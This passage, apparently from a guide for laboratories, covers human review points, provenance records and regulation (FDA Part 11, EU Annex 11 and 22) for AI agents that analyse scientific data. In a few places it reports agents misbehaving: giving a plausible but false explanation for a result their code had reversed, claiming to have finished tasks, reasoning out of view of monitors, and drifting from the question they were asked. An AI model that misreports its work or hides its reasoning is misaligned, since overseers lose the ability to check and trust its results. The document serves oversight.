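*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) tested this trade-off with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The study placed intermediate checks where a mathematical model predicted they would save the most time. Compared with a single check at the end, these checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The main experiment did not include approval of every step, and faster completion does not show that people caught more subtle errors.

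In DiscoveryAgent, the scientist can also step in at set points, between rounds that usually allow 10 or 25 queries. On the protein task, the run with a scientist produced a slightly better prediction model than the autonomous run (a median correlation with the measurements of 0.551 against 0.531). But the scientist's run also used a stronger model to write much of its code, so the gain may not be due to the review.

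For most data analysis, review at set points is the better choice. The raw data are read-only and the steps can run again, so a mistake found at the next review takes some time to fix but does no permanent damage. Risky actions such as moving an instrument or using up a sample still need approval beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar proposal from Microsoft to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. An agent may fail to detect its own uncertainty, though, so the laboratory should set the main review points in advance.

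### Five places to look

| When to review | What to review | Example with a protein plate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Question and scope | Which plate and which samples the result should cover |
| After it loads the data | Exclusions | How many wells it dropped, and under what rule |
| Before the main calculation | Choice of method | The shape of the standard curve, the blank correction and the dilution factors |
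| After the first results | Plots with individual points | Whether the standards follow the curve and the samples lie within its range |
| Before anyone uses the result | Final claims | Whether a reported difference is larger than the measurement error |

Scope is the first thing to check because later checks seldom reveal that an agent has answered the wrong question. The economist who worked with DiscoveryAgent wanted a description of insurance costs, but the system kept trying to establish causes and had to be corrected between rounds. Each of its causal analyses might have been sound, even though it didn't answer the economist's question.

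Reviewers should spend more time on exclusions than they usually do, because a wrong exclusion may not show in the main result, as with the eyes missing from the Moorfields analysis. A list of the exclusion rules, with the number of cases each one removed, would take a minute to read. Reviewers should also see a few of the excluded cases, especially borderline ones.

To check the method, the reviewer can judge a short written plan but must also confirm that the code follows it. In the Moorfields study, the code did not always do so. An audit agent is well suited to comparing the code with the plan, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the plan makes sense. That review would catch a mistake like grouping genes by the first letters of their names.

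The first plots should show individual measurements, labelled by position or sample name, because a summary can hide the pattern that reveals the fault. It helps to write down beforehand what the plot should look like. The scientist who spotted the 0.05 mm grid knew what spacing to expect. For a protein plate, the reviewer also needs to know roughly what concentration to expect.

Software can trace many of the report's numbers to their sources, and an audit agent can look for the evidence behind the rest. The scientist should compare the conclusions with the plots and tables before reading the agent's explanation. A fluent explanation, like the one the Moorfields agent gave for its reversed effect, can make a strange result seem reasonable.

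None of these studies compared the five points with one another, so dividing time between them is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues found that almost half of the faulty analyses in their test first went wrong in the selection or transformation of data. A researcher with only half an hour should probably spend most of it on the exclusions and the method.

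## What records must be kept, and what do regulated laboratories require?

A reviewer or an audit agent can check a result only against what the laboratory has kept. In the protein measurement from the first section, the report contains one number, 1,000 micrograms per millilitre. Anyone recalculating it needs the plate file, the layout sheet and the code. They also need a record of the agent's choices to find out why it fitted a straight line to the standards or dropped a well. Most of this is easy to save during the analysis, but some of it cannot be recovered a year later.

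### What does a rerun need?

| Record | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The untouched instrument files, with a checksum for each | Somebody may have edited or re-exported a file |
| Database query | The exact query, its date, the database version and the records it returned | The same query may return different records next year |
| Code | Every script that ran, including those the agent wrote on the spot | The report's description of the method may leave out a step |
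| Environment | Versions of the operating system, programming language and libraries | An update can change how a function behaves |
| Parameters | All settings, including defaults, and the seed for any random numbers | A default may never have come up in the conversation |
| Model and prompts | The exact model version, its settings, the instructions and any skill files | Each of these can change the agent's choices |
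| Tool calls | The arguments, output and time of every call | They show what the agent did, whatever it reported |
| Human decisions | Approvals, corrections and exclusions, with a name and a reason | One remark from a researcher can change the result |

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single absorbance from 0.420 to 0.421 would give a completely different string. If the checksum matches, the file has not changed since somebody first calculated the checksum. But the file may have been wrong from the start, for example because the plate reader had already subtracted the blank, and a checksum can't detect that.

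The record of tool calls has to come from the harness, the software that runs the agent. Du and colleagues want software to keep a searchable log of every call, and they warn against accepting an agent's statement that it has finished a task in place of that log. They apply the same rule to permissions, so an agent's memory of an approval does not count as a record of it.

These records allow two kinds of rerun. Running the stored code on the same data in the same environment should give the same number. The last digits may differ because computers round after each addition and some parallel programs add numbers in an order that changes between runs, but the difference is usually too small to matter.

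Running the agent again is much less predictable. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) point out that workflows run by agents are non-deterministic, since each decision depends on the data and on earlier interactions. Saving the model version and the prompt does not solve this, as the varying exponents in the photoluminescence test showed. The provider may also withdraw the model within a few years, and then nobody can rerun the agent.

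A laboratory should therefore treat the stored code as the method behind a published number. Rerunning the agent is still a useful test of how much that number depends on choices the agent might make differently in another run.

### The record of one reported number

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives laboratories a common way to describe where a result came from. It has three basic classes. An *entity* is a thing such as a file or a number. An *activity* is a process that uses or produces entities, such as a measurement or a calculation. An *agent* is the person, organisation or software responsible for an activity, so researchers and AI systems are both agents in PROV.

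The record of the protein concentration could look like this:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the plate | Plate, instrument settings | Plate file | Researcher |
| Fit the standards | Plate file, layout sheet, fitting script | The line *A* = 0.020 + 0.0040*c* | AI agent |
| Calculate the concentration | The line, plate file, layout sheet, calculation script | 1,000 micrograms per millilitre | AI agent |
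| Write the report | The stored concentration | Draft report | AI agent |
| Approve the report | Draft report, plot of the standards | Signed report | Researcher |

The rows form a connected graph, because one activity uses what another has generated. A program can follow the links back from the signed report to the plate file. If somebody finds a mistake in the layout sheet, a query can also follow the links forwards and list every result that depends on that sheet.

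If the agent calculated the concentration without opening the layout sheet, the third row would have no link to that sheet, and a simple check could flag the missing link. But a link shows only that the agent opened the sheet, not that it used the dilution factors.

Standard PROV has no specific classes for prompts or language model calls, so Souza and colleagues added them. In their version, prompts and responses are entities, and each model call is an activity. Each use of a tool links to the model calls that informed it. The record also includes the model's name, provider and settings. A developer collects all this by adding one line above a tool's code and sending model calls through a small wrapper.

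The system was designed with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and a program scores them. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each decision also depends on the previous ones, so an error at layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers. A user can trace a suspicious decision back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to the layers that may need inspection.

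Souza and colleagues tested these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished. They did not measure how many errors the queries help people find. Their first version stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the design allows recording the versions of its tools. A laboratory that wants to rerun an analysis would need to save those versions too.

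### Why isn't a chat log enough?

A complete log of messages and tool calls contains most of the information in the PROV table, but the order makes it hard to use. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a six-hour run whose log has more than 800 entries. The log shows the order of the calls, but a reviewer wants to know which measurement supports a sentence in the report, who or what checked it, and whether a later draft reused a result that had already failed.

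Their solution is to give each claim its own record, separate from the text it appears in. One of their examples is a report with an accuracy of 87.4, when the results file has 84.7. The records would show the following:

1. The agent saves the results file and the draft report, each with an identifier and a hash (another word for a checksum).
2. A program extracts the claim from the draft and gives it an identifier.
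3. The claim's record points to the exact place in the results file that should support it.
4. A checker compares the two numbers and marks the claim as failed, with both values and the checker's own version.

A reviewer can then ask for every claim in the final report that failed or has no evidence, without reading the other 800 entries. Such records would make the automatic checks on reported numbers described earlier much easier, because the agent would have to identify the source of each number when it wrote the sentence.

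The design records separately whether a sentence *derives* from an earlier draft and whether a measurement *supports* it, which a log often does not clearly distinguish. If an agent copies a wrong concentration from draft to draft, the sentence's origin is clear, but no measurement supports it.

Yin and colleagues would also record discarded results, human instructions and changes of plan. If a later check contradicts an earlier one, both stay on file. A laboratory can hide confidential data, but the record must still show that the data exist so that a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

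This is a proposal, and Yin and colleagues list comparing reviewers with and without such records as future work. The best evidence for it comes from the DiscoveryAgent study, where an audit agent did far better with a structured trace than with the report alone. Yin and colleagues also leave open how much detail to keep. Recording every temporary file would make the important records hard to find, so they suggest identifiers and hashes for most files and full evidence links for selected claims. Existing formats can hold much of this, including PROV and RO-Crate, a standard for packaging research files with their descriptions. Some instrument software already records part of it. For example, Lightfall's logbook entries link a run's identifier to its tool calls.

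### Reasons that nobody wrote down

A laboratory can reconstruct a lot of what somebody did from ordinary data files, but not why they did it. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) examined about 118,000 images and spectra that an atomic force microscope had saved between 2023 and 2026. Using only timestamps and settings, they could divide the work into sessions and see when the operator zoomed in, moved to a new spot or repeated a measurement.

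The most time-consuming action was the retry, in which the operator took the same image again with different settings. In sessions that people seem to have run by hand, retries made up 19% of the measurements but 32% of the measuring time. Each retry meant that somebody had judged an image and decided to change something, but the files contain the new settings and not what was wrong with the old image. They also omit adjustments and failed attempts that the operator did not save.

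Other gaps made the data harder to interpret. Only about 20% of the records identified the material under the microscope. The laboratory tended to study one material for weeks or months at a time, so an apparent trend over the years might only reflect a change of sample. The files also didn't record when somebody replaced the probe, the fine tip that touches the surface, so Kalinin and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the calibration values instead. They found 360 separate periods when they counted changes of at least 25%, and 489 when they lowered the threshold to 15%, so the number of periods depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff.

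The files did not show who or what was in control, either. Very regular timing suggested a program, but it was not enough to tell whether that program was a fixed script or an AI agent. The files come from one microscope in one laboratory, and other laboratories may keep better notes. Still, a facility that starts using agents without recording who or what controlled the instrument will not be able to compare the agents' work with people's later.

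Kalinin and colleagues propose that an AI system's record of each decision include its goal, the evidence, the options it considered, the one it chose, any human override and the outcome. People would explain only their important choices, such as picking a region or stopping an experiment. For the protein plate, "well C4 excluded, bubble visible" takes a few seconds to write. Without that note, nobody can tell a year later whether the well was excluded because it had a bubble or because its reading was inconvenient.

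Many models write out their reasoning as they work. That text is worth keeping, but it is an incomplete record. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The stated reasoning can also be wrong. In the Moorfields study, for example, the agent offered an explanation for an effect that its own code had reversed. The data the agent opened and the alternatives it ran are more dependable evidence, and the harness can log both.

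### Which laboratories have to follow legal rules?

Most academic research falls outside the rules described below. In the United States, eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) sets out the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records in place of paper ones. It applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require and to those submitted to the agency under the main US laws on food, drugs and public health. A company that uses a protein assay to decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale is covered, but a university group that uses the same assay for a journal article is normally exempt.

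The European texts are part of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines consistently and safely. Annex 11 covers computer systems, and the new Annex 22 will cover AI. Both concern the manufacture of medicines and their active ingredients, so they don't apply to basic research either. A university that makes a medicine for a clinical trial may well have to follow such rules, because they depend on the purpose of the work, whatever the type of institution.

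### Validation and audit trails in Part 11

Part 11 has no rules specific to AI, but several of its general requirements matter for agents. The laboratory must validate its system by showing that it is accurate, reliable and consistent in its intended use, and that it can detect invalid or altered records. An agent that changes its method from run to run would have difficulty meeting the consistency requirement, whereas a fixed routine that the agent calls is much easier to validate.

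The system must also keep an audit trail, a secure log in which the computer automatically records and time-stamps each action by an operator that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information, so if a technician corrects a dilution factor from 20 to 10, the trail must preserve the 20. The laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

A hash chain, which Yin and colleagues suggest for high-stakes work, is one way to make tampering visible. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous hash:

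*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *H* is a function such as SHA-256. Changing entry 5 changes *h*<sub>5</sub>, and therefore every later hash. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the laboratory should regularly store a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

Where appropriate, the system must enforce the permitted order of steps. A laboratory could do this by writing the order into ordinary code, as in the hybrid workflows described earlier. An electronic signature must belong to one individual and show that person's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Only its owner may use it, so an agent should not sign a report with a scientist's login, even if the scientist tells it to.

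According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some provisions on validation, audit trails and record keeping. That discretion doesn't extend to the underlying regulations that require the records.

An audit trail protects the record from hidden changes, but it cannot show that the number was right when the system first stored it.

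### Where do Annex 11 and Annex 22 stand?

The 2011 version of Annex 11 is still in force and, according to Scilife, another software vendor, will apply until a revised version takes effect. European regulators consulted on a revised version and the first draft of Annex 22 from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) aims to give the European Commission final texts of both annexes in the last quarter of 2026 (*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, 2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, list early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so its wording may change.

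The draft *Annex 22*, published for consultation by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, covers only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft excludes them by name, so making a language model's answers repeatable would not be enough to allow its use in these applications. For less critical work, a qualified person must take responsibility for ensuring that the output is suitable.

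This restriction may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts which safeguards could make that acceptable and whether generative AI should stay barred from some decisions regardless of safeguards. It had not decided when it wrote the page.

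Lifting the ban would leave other obstacles. The draft requires a laboratory to test a model on data that was not used to train it. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models fit such requirements badly because their users don't know what was in the training data. Testing on new measurements from the laboratory's own instruments would largely solve that problem, since they did not exist when the developer trained the model. The draft also requires evidence of which features of the data led to a decision, which is harder to provide because a model's own explanation may not be accurate.

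A manufacturer could probably still use an agent to write analysis code, then validate the code and run it without the agent. The code would then be ordinary software subject to Annex 11. The draft of Annex 22 does not address this case directly, so the manufacturer would be wise to ask its inspectors first.

If a laboratory tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft Annex 22 calls for the laboratory to monitor that person's training and consistency and to keep records of the reviews. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case in which a drug company used an AI tool to rate manufacturing incidents by risk, and staff approved each rating. Months later, someone compared the company's sites and noticed that one had no incidents rated high-risk. The model had been trained on data from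 a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave incidents low ratings when the terms from its training data were missing. Each rating had looked reasonable by itself, so the pattern was visible only in the accumulated records.

### What does a model update mean for a validated method?

Validation applies to the system the laboratory tested. If the provider replaces the model behind an agent, the evidence from the old version no longer shows how the method performs. The draft of Annex 22 would require the laboratory to assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and to justify a decision not to retest. A new type of plate could count as a change, because the draft includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input.

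The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* takes a similar approach to all computer systems. It requires fresh validation for significant changes that could affect patients, products or data. A laboratory remains fully responsible for any outside service it relies on, and its contract should let it test new versions before release. A provider of a general-purpose language model may not agree to that, but the laboratory can at least request a fixed, dated version, log which version produced each response, and stop the analysis if the version changes unexpectedly.

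Retesting can take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a method's error rate is under 1%, a laboratory would need to test it on 299 independent cases without an error, by the same reasoning as for the 30-case test described earlier. The draft of Annex 22 also expects a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so somebody has to measure how often people get the analysis wrong.

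An agent's behaviour can change without an update from the provider. A colleague may edit a skill file, or the agent may save a lesson from an earlier session and apply it to the next plate. Du and colleagues recommend that experts evaluate and approve such changes before they take effect, and that the laboratory number each version so it can go back to an older one. For a validated method, switching off the agent's memory would be simplest.

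Keeping the calculation in a validated routine also reduces the work after each model update. A new model cannot alter the routine's arithmetic, so the existing tests of the curve fit and the dilution step remain valid. The laboratory still has to test whether the new model gives the routine the right plate and layout sheet and reports the output correctly.
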